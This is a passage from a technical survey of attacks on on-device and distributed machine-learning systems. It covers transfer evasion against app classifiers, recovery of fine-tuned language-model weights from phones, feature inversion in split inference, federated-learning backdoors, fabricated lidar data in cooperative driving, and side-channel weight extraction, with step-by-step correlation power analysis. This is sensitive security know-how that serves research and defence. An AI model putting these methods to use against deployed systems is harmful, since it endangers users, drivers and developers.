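Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, fooled all ten apps they tested by finding a similar public model and transferring attacks from it. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen improved on this method. They first compare the app's model with public ones, layer by layer, to find its parent and see which layers the developer retrained. They then fine-tune the parent in the same way, but only to separate one class, such as stop signs, from another. The attack on this surrogate works best when the other class is the one the app's model most often confuses with the first.

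| Task | Attack made on the public parent | Surrogate, random second class | Surrogate, most confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures of objects | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Each success rate comes from 50 images of a single class, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Huang and Chen found an improvement over the public parent in every comparison they ran. Knowing how the developer had adapted the model helped the attacker more than having the parent's weights alone.

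Huang and Chen also searched 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 53 that used fine-tuned public models. They found adversarial images that fooled 38 of these apps (71.7%), including ones that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs. The percentage doesn't measure how often an attack on a given app succeeds. Some attacks failed because the app had no readable list of classes, and others because the researchers couldn't find enough training images, for instance of prostate cancer.

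The related model can also come from another platform. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attacked iPhone apps by using the models in the apps' Android versions as surrogates.

### Language models on phones

Phones can now run small language models. Huang, Zheng and colleagues mention two versions of Google's Gemma 4 meant for mobile devices. *TZ-LLM* (2025) warns that a proprietary model on a phone could leak because users can jailbreak the device, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions. Such a model may cost millions of dollars to develop, so a leak could be far more expensive than the loss of a small image classifier.

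Fine-tuning a public language model creates the same weakness found in image classifiers. Some developers disguise their private weights before the unprotected part of the phone computes with them. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that their ArrowMatch attack defeated lightweight versions of this protection. It recovered the private weights by comparing the directions of the disguised weights and the public model's weights to match them.

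Breaking into an app doesn't always expose the model's weights. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 had no proper way to stop outsiders from using the model behind the app. If that model runs on a server, the intruder can query it at the developer's expense but still has only black-box access.

### Is on-device deployment the same as white-box access?

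*ModelObfuscator* (2023) argues that on-device models enable white-box attacks because an attacker can unpack the app and read the model. This is true for evasion attacks if the attacker can read and convert the model, and it is the model they want to fool. Otherwise, the attacker has less than white-box access.

| What the device holds | What the attacker gets | Setting for evasion |
|---|---|---|
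| The target model, readable and convertible | Architecture, weights and nearly exact gradients | White-box, if there are no unknown defences |
| The target model, in a form the attacker can run but not read | Unlimited queries | Black-box without a query limit |
| A compressed or fine-tuned relative of the target | Gradients of a similar model | Gray-box |
| An app that queries a model on a server | Queries | Black-box |

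Even an attacker in the first row may not know the whole system. A banking app could check a face on the phone and then send the photo to a server, where a different model checks it again. The attacker would learn nothing about the second model from the phone, so an image that fools the first model might not fool the second.

The attacker also has to get the altered input into the model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider this the less practical part of many attacks, because users normally control what images go into their own phones. To make a stranger's skin-cancer app give a wrong result, an attacker would have to tamper with that person's photograph. This is much less of an obstacle with apps that check identity, because the attacker may be the user. Sun and colleagues found that many of the models they extracted recognised faces, read identity cards or checked that a live person was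 on camera. A fraudster can prepare an attack on such a model at home and then hold the altered image up to their own phone.

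## What does a hacked device reveal when it holds part of a system?

Many devices don't hold a complete model for an intruder to copy. Some run only the first layers of a model and leave the rest to a server. Others train a model jointly with thousands of other devices, or pool their sensor data with their neighbours. An intruder on such a device may learn only part of the system, but can often send data that the rest of the system trusts, which someone with only a copied model can't do.

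### Split inference

Split inference divides a neural network between a device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends the result, a list of numbers called intermediate features, to the server, which runs the remaining layers:

f(x) = s(d(x))

Here d is the device part, s is the server part, and z = d(x) is the list of features. Splitting the model this way spares a phone most of the computation, according to *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023). Developers often end the device part with a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, so the phone sends less data.

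An intruder on the device, an eavesdropper on the link and a dishonest server each see a different part of the system.

| | Device intruder | Eavesdropper | Dishonest server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private inputs | Those of the hacked device | None | None |
| Device part d | Known | Unknown, unless obtained elsewhere | Often known |
| Server part s | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Features z | Those of the hacked device | Those sent over the link, if unencrypted | Those of every device |
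| What the attacker can alter | Inputs and features | Features, if the attacker can intercept and replace them | The answers |

The company running the server often knows the device's part of the model because it trained both parts. *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022) assumes that the cloud has the whole network's structure and parameters.

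Research on split inference focuses mostly on threats from the server. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026), for example, assumes the devices are trustworthy and protects their data from servers that might try to read it, which never receive the secret key. This threat model doesn't cover a hacked device, where an intruder could read the data before the device protects it.

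### Rebuilding private images from features

An attacker who hacks a device doesn't need to reconstruct its images, because the originals are already on it. But devices of the same type usually run the same part of the model, so hacking one can help the attacker interpret features intercepted from the others.

Inputs can be reconstructed from the features a device sends only if those features keep enough information. Suppose a device has two inputs, a and b, and sends a + b and a − b. If the features are 5 and 1, the inputs must be 3 and 2. If the device sends only the sum, many pairs of inputs fit. Later layers tend to keep less information about the input, so splitting the model at a later layer usually makes reconstruction harder.

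*How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested reconstruction at three levels of attacker knowledge, defined only by what the attacker knows about the device part of the model, not the server part. A white-box attacker knows the device part's architecture and weights. A gray-box attacker knows some of the architecture but not the defender's changes to it. A black-box attacker sees only the features. All three attackers also know what the model is for, have images similar to the private ones and receive the features undistorted.

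The white-box attack starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly adjusts it:

x ← x − η · ∇ₓ[distance between d(x) and z + roughness of x]

The step size is η, and the roughness term penalizes abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. The image changes gradually until its features match the intercepted ones.

In the black-box attack, the attacker trains a second network, G, to turn features back into images. They pass their own images x′ through the device part, record the features and train G until G(d(x′)) is close to x′. They then apply G to the intercepted features. The attacker needs to run the device part, which an intruder on any one device can do, but doesn't need to read it. The gray-box attack is the same, except that the attacker designs G to mirror what they know of the architecture.

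Liu and colleagues put the first two of a classifier's four convolutional blocks on the device and gave the attacker about a sixth of the CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how similar the rebuilt images were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Protection | Classifier accuracy | White-box | Black-box | Gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 0.988 | 0.999 | – |
| Random noise added to the features | 74.9% | 0.914 | 0.930 | – |
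| VIB, which trains the device part to keep less of the input | 88.2% | 0.036 | 0.984 | – |
| Extra compressing layers on the device | 90.6% | 0.005 | 0.815 | 0.930 |
| SiftFunnel, the paper's own defence | 85.5% | 0.005 | 0.542 | 0.765 |

With no defence in place, an attacker could rebuild the images almost perfectly, with or without the weights. Adding noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 13 percentage points and barely hindered the attacks. Knowing the architecture helped the attacker considerably against the two strongest defences.

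The white-box attack did worse than the black-box one in every row, which suggests, as with evasion, that the white-box attack was weak. Its search can get stuck on an image that only partly matches, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack good methods of this kind. A score of 0.005 is therefore not evidence that the defence would stop a white-box attacker.

Another of their tests suggests that SiftFunnel's features hold more than the gray-box attack recovered. The defence reduces the features the device sends and has the server compensate for what is missing. On a different network, ResNet-18, an attack on the transmitted features scored 0.30, while an attack on the server's restored features scored 0.82. The server computes the restored features from the transmitted ones, so any information they contain about the image was already in what the device sent. Liu and colleagues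 call the stronger attack idealised because it requires full knowledge of the server's part of the network. That objection is reasonable if the attacker is an eavesdropper, but whoever runs the server has that knowledge.

An attacker may not need many images either. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes a black-box attack that trains on fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features. An intruder who fed one photograph per second through a hacked device could collect that many pairs in under 70 minutes.

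Split learning, a related method, trains the two parts together, which exposes the features during training too. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), a server that knew only the size of the device part's inputs and outputs rebuilt training images about as well as one that knew that part's architecture. *UnSplit* (2021) points out that such a server is hard to rank against an ordinary black-box attacker, because the server receives features computed from real training data but can't choose its own queries.

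### Fooling the server from a hacked device

An intruder who wants to fool the server with an altered image lacks half of the gradient. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the whole system is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · ∇_zL

where J is a table showing how each feature responds to each input. The intruder can calculate J from the device part, but ∇_zL, which shows how the loss responds to each feature, depends on the server part.

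Suppose the device holds part of the three-input classifier from the first section. It turns the inputs a, b and c into the features 2a − b and c, and the server adds the first feature to half of the second. The intruder knows that lowering a and raising b lowers the first feature as fast as possible, but not whether the server counts that feature for or against the positive label. They have to guess this for both features, so they will choose the best change to the image one time in four, compared with one in eight for someone who knows nothing.

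There appears to be no published test of an evasion attack prepared using only the device part. An intruder could train a surrogate for the server part or, if the server returns its answers to the device, use queries to estimate ∇_zL. The section on partial knowledge covers what attackers gain from knowing the early layers.

The intruder can also leave the image alone and change the features directly. In the example, the image (1, 1, 1) gives the features (1, 1) and a score of 1.5. If the device sends (−1, 1) instead, the score is −0.5 and the label flips. On a real camera, an intruder could record the features of an empty corridor and send them again while somebody walks through it. Replaying features this way requires no gradients and no knowledge of either part of the model.

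Zhang, Abdi and colleagues tested attacks that change features, with the attacker on the link between the device and the server rather than on the device itself. They attacked several classifiers using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the models had labelled correctly. The table gives success rates for one classifier, ResNet152, where ε is the maximum change to each pixel or feature.

| Where the attacker makes the change | PGD, ε = 0.003 | PGD, ε = 0.015 | Square Attack, ε = 0.015 |
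|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 88.1% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Features after the first block | 65.5% | 99.1% | 68.8% |
| Features after the third block | 43.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% |
| Features after the last block | 1.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues conclude that features are harder to attack than images, and that later features are the hardest. Their PGD attacks use the weights of the server part, which an intruder on the device normally lacks. Square Attack needs only the model's output scores, so it is closer to what an intruder could do.

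However, the limit on changes makes less sense for features than for images. A limit on pixel changes keeps them hard to see, but nobody looks at the features, and they have no fixed range. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues defend the limit as a starting point for research. A real intruder could ignore the limit and replace every feature, so the low success rates in the last row don't show that a late split protects the server from a hacked device.

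The server could look for features that seem abnormal, but radio links also corrupt data by accident. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) notes that existing detectors typically assume transmission adds no noise.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on many devices, called clients. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server combines all the returned weights into the next version. An intruder on one client therefore has white-box knowledge of the shared model but doesn't see the other clients' data.

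Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much this helps with evasion. They divided each dataset among 40 clients and had each client prepare adversarial examples on its own model to use against the others. For comparison, an outsider prepared examples on a separately trained model. They also tested what they call black-box insiders, which are clients that trained alone, and gray-box insiders, which are clients whose personalised models learn from each other but end up with different weights.

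| Data and training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, insider | Accuracy under attack, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, personalised | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, trained alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Celebrity faces, shared model | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| Celebrity faces, personalised | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces, trained alone | 61% | 37% | 34% |

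The insider fooled the shared model every time. On CIFAR-10 the outsider did almost as well, but its surrogate model was trained by the same federated method with a different random seed, and most real outsiders couldn't make one that good. The clients that trained alone were right only 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any attack, so they may be less robust than they look.

Kim and colleagues also combined personalised models with adversarial training. They report that this made clients at least 60% more robust to insiders, in relative terms, than adversarial training of a shared model did. Monitoring training wouldn't catch these insiders, because they can behave honestly until it ends and then prepare the attack on their own devices.

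So far, the insider has done nothing that a person with a copy of the model couldn't do. But clients also help to write the model. In the usual method, the server averages the clients' weights in proportion to the number of training examples each client reports:

w_new = Σ nₖwₖ / Σ nₖ

*An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020) describes an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a client claims to have a very large number of examples. If 99 honest clients report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 9,900, the attacker's weights count for half of the new model.

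Giving every client an equal share doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that one of the model's weights is 0.5, that 99 honest clients leave it there, and that the attacker wants it to be 0.6. The attacker sends 10.5, and the average is (99 × 0.5 + 10.5)/100 = 0.6.

An attacker can use this influence to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Enthoven and Al-Ars give the examples of a phone keyboard that suggests a particular brand and an image filter that marks pictures of a politician as inappropriate. A server could reject a value as extreme as 10.5, but Bhagoji and colleagues, cited in the same survey, made such attacks stealthier and got past rules designed to limit any one client's influence.

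### Cooperative perception

In cooperative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects its own sensors can't see. Most of the research uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams and produces a cloud of points. Vehicles can share the raw points, features computed from them, or just boxes marking the detected objects.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied an attacker who controls one of the cars. What the victim perceives is

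y = g(victim's data, attacker's data + δ, other cars' data)

and the attacker chooses δ to make a car appear or disappear at a particular place. The attacker can read the shared model's weights, because the hacked car runs it too. The difficulty is time. A new lidar frame arrives about every 100 milliseconds, and the attacker has to send false data before seeing what the victim's sensors recorded in that frame. Zhang, Jin and colleagues solved this by calculating the change from the previous frame and moving it to the target's new position.

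If the cars share raw points, the attacker doesn't need the model's weights to work out where the laser beams would have hit an imaginary car and add points there. If they share features, the attacker uses the weights to run one step of PGD per frame. Adding false boxes requires no calculation. The table shows results from 300 simulated scenarios per attack, each with three to five connected cars.

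| Shared data | Needs the weights | Made a car appear | Made a car disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | No | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | Yes | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Boxes | No | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The success figures for making cars appear are generous, since any overlap between the false detection and the intended place counted as a success. Even so, attackers without the weights succeeded in most scenarios. The sharing rules let an attacker add a box but not delete one sent by an honest car that had seen the object.

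The attacks also worked in real time on three cars at a test site, where they caused hazards such as emergency braking and collisions.

Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the hacked car is a legitimate participant and alters the data before its software signs or encrypts the message. Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead have each car share a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. If the combined data show a car in an area that an honest car sees as free, the system raises an alarm. This works only if at least one honest car can see the area.

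They report that this defence detects 91.5% of attacks, with false alarms in under 3% of cases. Detection rates are lower when broken down by attack, at 80% to 85% for cars that the attacker invented and only 38% to 43% for cars that the attacker hid.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) avoids such checks by shifting the apparent position of real cars. Each shift is at most half a metre, but over several frames a car in the next lane seems to drift into the victim's path. In a driving simulator, this made the victim brake unnecessarily in 9 of 12 cases. Making an approaching car seem to move away raised the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 cases. The free-space check caught only 4.6% of shifts under half a metre, because the false outline overlaps most of the true one.

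The attacker didn't need the victim's exact model. Attacks prepared on one network succeeded 87.5% of the time against a car using a different network, compared with 73.3% against a car using the same network. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that the attack exploits the reported position of an object, which every network in the group has to preserve.

They also propose a defence that compares the cars' features only around objects that affect the victim's driving. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half in data from real vehicles. It works mainly because the attacker amplifies the false features to outweigh those from cars that haven't been hacked. In single-frame tests without amplification, it detected only 9% to 15% of the attacks on simulated data, but those attacks also succeeded less often, in 42% to 68% of cases.

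### What an attacker can write

Someone who copies a federated model from an app and someone who hacks a client during training can have the same knowledge, and so get the same label under every definition compared earlier. But the person with the copy can only prepare attacks on the model, while the person who hacked the client can change the model that everyone else receives. The attacker who forges lidar boxes can even be black-box in every sense and still put a fake car on the victim's map.

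The NIST taxonomy counts such powers as capabilities, but its white-box, gray-box and black-box labels don't cover them. The record used earlier to compare three attackers therefore needs another row for a hacked participant, stating what the attacker can write and who relies on it. This row also affects the choice of defence, because encrypting the device's copy of the weights may hide them from an intruder but doesn't stop the intruder from sending false features.

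Write access can also let an attacker learn more. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) shows that a malicious split-learning server can steer the training of the device's part of the model so that its features become easy to turn back into private data. Enthoven and Al-Ars describe a similar attack by a federated client who wants to know what another client's images of some class look like. The attacker generates rough imitations, gives them a false label and trains on them. The victim's next update corrects the error and so reveals more about the real images. The attack works best with few clients, because in a large group the server picks participants at random and averaging dilutes the attacker's influence. It also assumes that the attacker and the victim each have a class of images that the other lacks.

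## What do power use and electromagnetic emissions reveal?

An attacker who holds a device but finds no flaw in its software can still measure the current it draws, or use a probe near its chip to measure electromagnetic emissions. Switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes a little energy and gives off a weak electromagnetic signal, so both measurements change with the operations the chip performs and the numbers it handles.

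Since the 1990s, cryptographers have extracted secret keys from smart cards using traces, which are recordings of a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions. A chip that runs a neural network holds more kinds of secret. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) lists the hardware configuration and the model's architecture, weights and inputs, in order from the black-box setting towards the white-box one. An attacker usually needs to know the architecture to extract the weights, and both to extract the inputs.

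### Patterns in a trace

A network repeats a few operations many times. On a simple chip that performs one operation at a time, the repetitions are visible in the trace. If the trace has three long blocks that contain 50, 30 and 10 copies of the same short pattern, the network probably has three layers of 50, 30 and 10 neurons. Cryptographers call this method simple power analysis.

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, used it on two microcontrollers, which are small processors for appliances and sensors. The timing also revealed each layer's activation function, which turns a neuron's total into its output. ReLU only has to compare the total with zero, while the sigmoid needs an exponential and a division, and its timing varies with the input. According to *BlackJack* (2023), which repeated the attack to test a defence, Batina and colleagues used correlation to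 find where one layer ended and the next began. The neurons in a layer all receive the same inputs, while those in the next layer receive the first layer's outputs, so an attacker can check whether the trace better matches a neuron in the same layer or the next one.

Much larger models also leave readable patterns. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded a trace of a small language model producing one piece of text. The trace showed the model looking up its input, running its sixteen main blocks in turn and computing the final scores. The researchers already knew the model's design, which makes such a pattern easier to recognise.

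When a chip runs many calculations at once, their patterns of power use or electromagnetic emissions overlap. Attackers can then record traces from chips whose setup they know and train a classifier to match the victim's trace to a known setup. Lomet and colleagues did this with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. From a single trace, they identified how many calculations the chip ran in parallel and how many bits it used per number, with over 95% accuracy. Averaging four traces removed the remaining errors.

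But their attacker knew the model and the design software, and had only eight configurations to choose from. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, lists a similar attack on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, in which the attacker identified the victim's network from a known set. Both attackers chose from a list, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar design.

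### Correlation power analysis

Attackers can't read weights from a trace by eye, because multiplying by 0.3 looks almost the same as multiplying by 0.4. They recover weights with correlation power analysis (CPA), which predicts the leakage that each guess of a secret value would produce, then ranks the guesses by how well those predictions correlate with measured traces.

CPA takes advantage of the way a neuron adds up its weighted inputs. The chip can't do it all in one step, so it keeps a running sum:

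z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here w(i) is a secret weight and x(i) is the input it multiplies. The attack goes as follows:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record a trace each time.
2. Guess a value for w(0) and calculate the running sum it would produce for each input.
3. Use a leakage model to convert each sum into a predicted signal strength.
4. Calculate how well the predictions correlate with the signal at the moment the chip stores the sum.
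5. Repeat this for every possible value of w(0) and keep the one with the highest correlation.
6. Use that value to calculate z(1) for every input, then attack w(1) in the same way.

Recovering weights one at a time takes far fewer guesses than recovering them all at once. A typical small filter in an image classifier has nine weights. If each weight has 8 bits, it has 256 possible values, and the nine together have about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations. Guessing the weights in turn takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

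The two common leakage models count bits. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in a value. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one. If a chip overwrites 7 (0111 in binary) with 8 (1000), the Hamming weight of the new value is 1, but the Hamming distance is 4 because every bit changes. The distance model usually suits registers, the small stores where a chip keeps the numbers it is working on.

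Step 4 uses Pearson's correlation coefficient:

ρ = Σ(hⱼ − h̄)(tⱼ − t̄) / √[Σ(hⱼ − h̄)² · Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²]

For trace j, hⱼ is the predicted signal and tⱼ is the measured one, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the measurements rise and fall exactly in step with the predictions, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the result.

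Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker also considers the value 1. The table shows the products and the number of ones in each.

| Input | Weight 5: product | Ones | Weight 1: product | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 = 101 | 2 | 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 = 1010 | 2 | 2 = 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 3 = 11 | 2 |
| 7 | 35 = 100011 | 3 | 7 = 111 | 3 |

With only the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are (2, 2, 4) for weight 5 and (1, 1, 2) for weight 1. The first list is double the second, so both guesses correlate perfectly with a noise-free signal, and the attacker can't tell which is right. If the attacker adds the input 7, the correct guess still has a correlation of 1, but the wrong one falls to 0.64.

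Trying more inputs can't separate a weight of 5 from a weight of 10 by this count. The products for 10 are 10, 20, 30 and 70, which have the same numbers of ones as those for 5, because doubling a whole number in binary only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can tell the two weights apart if the running sum isn't 0 before the product is added. Starting from a sum of 1, the predicted counts are (2, 3, 1, 2) for weight 5 and (3, 3, 5, 4) for weight 10, which correlate at −0.85. The first weight in a sum always starts from 0, so the attacker may have to keep several candidates for it until the next weight shows which one fits.

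### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Batina and colleagues combined pattern reading with CPA to recover whole small networks. They could estimate weights to within about 0.01, and *BlackJack* reports that their copies lost less than 1% in classification accuracy. Their attacker knew some of the inputs but had no training data and didn't know the architecture, which is closer to the black-box setting than the starting point of later attacks on larger chips.

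A microcontroller that does one multiplication at a time is an easy target. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied how the attack changes when a chip computes several neurons at once. The attacker predicts the signal from one neuron, so the signals from the others are noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the one neuron's signal divided by the variance of the noise. If the neurons varied equally and independently, it would be 1 with two neurons, 1/3 with four and 1/15 with sixteen. In the researchers' simulations, the ratio approached zero once more than 16 neurons ran in parallel, even with perfect measuring equipment. With enough neurons in parallel, the attacker needs a probe small enough to pick up just one part of the chip.

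Graphics processing units (GPUs) run hundreds of threads, or parallel strands of a program, and their timing varies from run to run. Earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered architectures but not weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras, drones and robots.

Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker who can open the device, knows the model's architecture and owns a second, identical board. The attacker runs networks with known weights on the second board to find where to hold the probe and when each weight leaks. The researchers also had to reverse-engineer Nvidia's software to learn the order in which it adds up the products.

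The researchers spent ten days collecting traces on the older board and another one or two aligning them. On the newer board, each step took about a day. They could then extract a weight every five or six minutes. At six minutes each, extracting the 550,000 weights of a small image classifier would take one such setup about six years, although an attacker could divide the work among many computers. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards.

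Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked the newer of the two boards, the Jetson Orin Nano, while it used its Tensor Cores. These units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do most of the work in large models. The extra parallelism should have made the attack harder, but part of it worked in the attacker's favour. One Tensor Core instruction produces 16 sums that use the same weight with different inputs. *Kraken* therefore predicts the signal from all of them together:

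P = Σ HD(old sumᵢ, new sumᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance. Activity that earlier attacks treated as noise became part of the signal. This doesn't work on the design Brosch and colleagues studied, where parallel neurons share an input but have different weights, because the attacker would have to guess all the weights at once.

An image classifier also reuses the same weight when it moves a filter to another part of the image. The researchers combined the signals from several such moments, a technique that cryptographers had developed to defeat masking, a defence covered in the section on protections. With three moments combined, one weight's correct value ranked first after about 10,000 traces. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces needed without this technique, compared with millions in *BarraCUDA*.

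The close-range attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. To isolate each weight, the attacker set three of the four inputs in a sum to zero. An attacker can't choose inputs this way with a language model, which replaces each piece of text with a fixed list of numbers before the first calculation.

*Kraken* also includes an exploratory test on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. An antenna 100 cm away, on the other side of a pane of glass, picked up a signal that depended on the model's weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and had to choose the last from 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of the three weight tables tested, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

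They say exploiting the leak at this distance is not yet practical. The attack could become more useful against a fine-tuned public model. Many developers leave the public weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, so the attacker would only need to extract the additional ones.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker already had | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | Some inputs | Small networks, approximately |
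| *BarraCUDA* | Two Jetson boards | Architecture, an identical board, inputs | A small number, in early layers |
| *Kraken*, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | Architecture, freely chosen inputs | All 288 in one layer |
| *Kraken*, 100 cm | RTX 4090 | Architecture, inputs, seven of eight weights | The eighth, in one case out of three |

Under the NIST definitions, the attackers in the last three rows were already gray-box before taking any measurements. *BarraCUDA* also required the attacker to choose the inputs when the weights were 8-bit integers, but not when they were 16-bit floating-point numbers.

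### Why weights are harder to extract than keys

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that a cryptographic key is short, while a network may have millions or billions of weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue that size is not the main problem. Their criticism is more credible because three of them, Horvath, Batina and Yarom, also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*.

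They simulated an attacker with an unrealistic advantage. Each trace contained the exact, noise-free Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running sum, and the attacker knew which number belonged to which model weight. For comparison, they simulated the same kind of attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. The table gives the number of traces needed to recover the AES key or to copy an image classifier without losing accuracy.

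| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 | Under 10 |
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The figures for the networks use the Hamming distance, which worked better. With the Hamming weight, the small network took 20,000 traces.

The difficulty of the attack seems to depend more on a model's depth than on its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers. The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the next-to-last layer after about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which Qaiss and colleagues priced at more than $5,000. In VGG-11, the number of traces needed rose with each layer, from 500 for the second to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

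These copies were as accurate as the originals but not identical. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, the attack didn't recover every weight of the small network exactly. One cause is rounding. The networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart the further they are from zero. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the running sum is 8, the input is 1 and the true weight is 0.5. The next possible weight is about 0.5005. These weights give sums of 8.5 and 8.5005, and the chip stores both as 8.5. This input produces the same signal for either weight, so recording it again won't help distinguish them. The problem gets worse as the sum grows. For the second weight in a sum, Qaiss and colleagues found that a neighbouring guess gave the same result for about half of the inputs. Late in a long sum, it gave the same result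 for almost all of them.

A cipher doesn't have this problem, because its designers want any change in the key to scramble the result.

CPA also needs varied inputs, as the toy example showed when 7 was missing. The attacker can choose the images that go into the first layer but not the numbers that reach the later ones. A classifier discards details that don't distinguish the classes, and its ReLU units turn every negative number into zero, so the later layers receive fewer distinct values. In a cipher, by contrast, each step makes the data more random.

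Qaiss and colleagues got more variety in the later layers by using real photographs instead of the random pixels used in earlier attacks. Because an image classifier applies the same weight at many positions, they also chose the position where the inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when they used one fixed position and succeeded when they chose the best position for each weight.

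The sign of a weight can also be ambiguous. If all the inputs are positive, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give products that differ only in the sign bit. The predictions for the two weights then differ by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. In the last layer of the small network, choosing the wrong sign made some copies consistently misclassify one class. Qaiss and colleagues could detect the error with a few labelled images and fix it by flipping the signs.

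The attacker has to calculate the inputs to each layer from the layers already recovered, so early mistakes could ruin everything that follows, but many of them fade. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding removed the effect from over 80% of the running sums within a few steps. Rounding therefore makes exact weights hard to find, but it also makes many of the remaining errors harmless. ReLU removes some errors too, because it turns a slightly wrong negative number into the same zero as the right one.

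A close copy of a model is enough for an evasion attack. Adversarial examples made on the copy built from 5,000 traces fooled the original about as often as those made with the true weights. Even a few extracted layers help an attacker (see the section on partial knowledge).

### What happens with realistic noise?

Real traces contain noise from the rest of the chip and from the measuring equipment. Qaiss and colleagues couldn't determine the noise level from *BarraCUDA*'s published data, so they estimated it by simulating the same kind of network and adding noise until their attack recovered about as many weights as *BarraCUDA* did. This happened when the noise had a standard deviation of 850 bits.

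That is much larger than the signal. If the bits of a 16-bit number behaved like coin flips, the number of ones would typically vary by about 2. The correct weight would then have a correlation of about 2/850, or 0.002. With 12.24 million traces, chance produces correlations of around 0.0003, so the correct weight still stands out from unrelated values. Nearby values predict nearly the same signal, though, and are much harder to rule out.

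*BarraCUDA* tested its attack on networks with random weights and calculated each step from the true earlier weights rather than the extracted ones. Under those conditions, the simulated attack recovered 85.8% of the first layer's weights exactly. Qaiss and colleagues then tried a trained network, EfficientNet-B0, with realistic images, and let errors carry over from one weight to the next. With the same noise and 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's.

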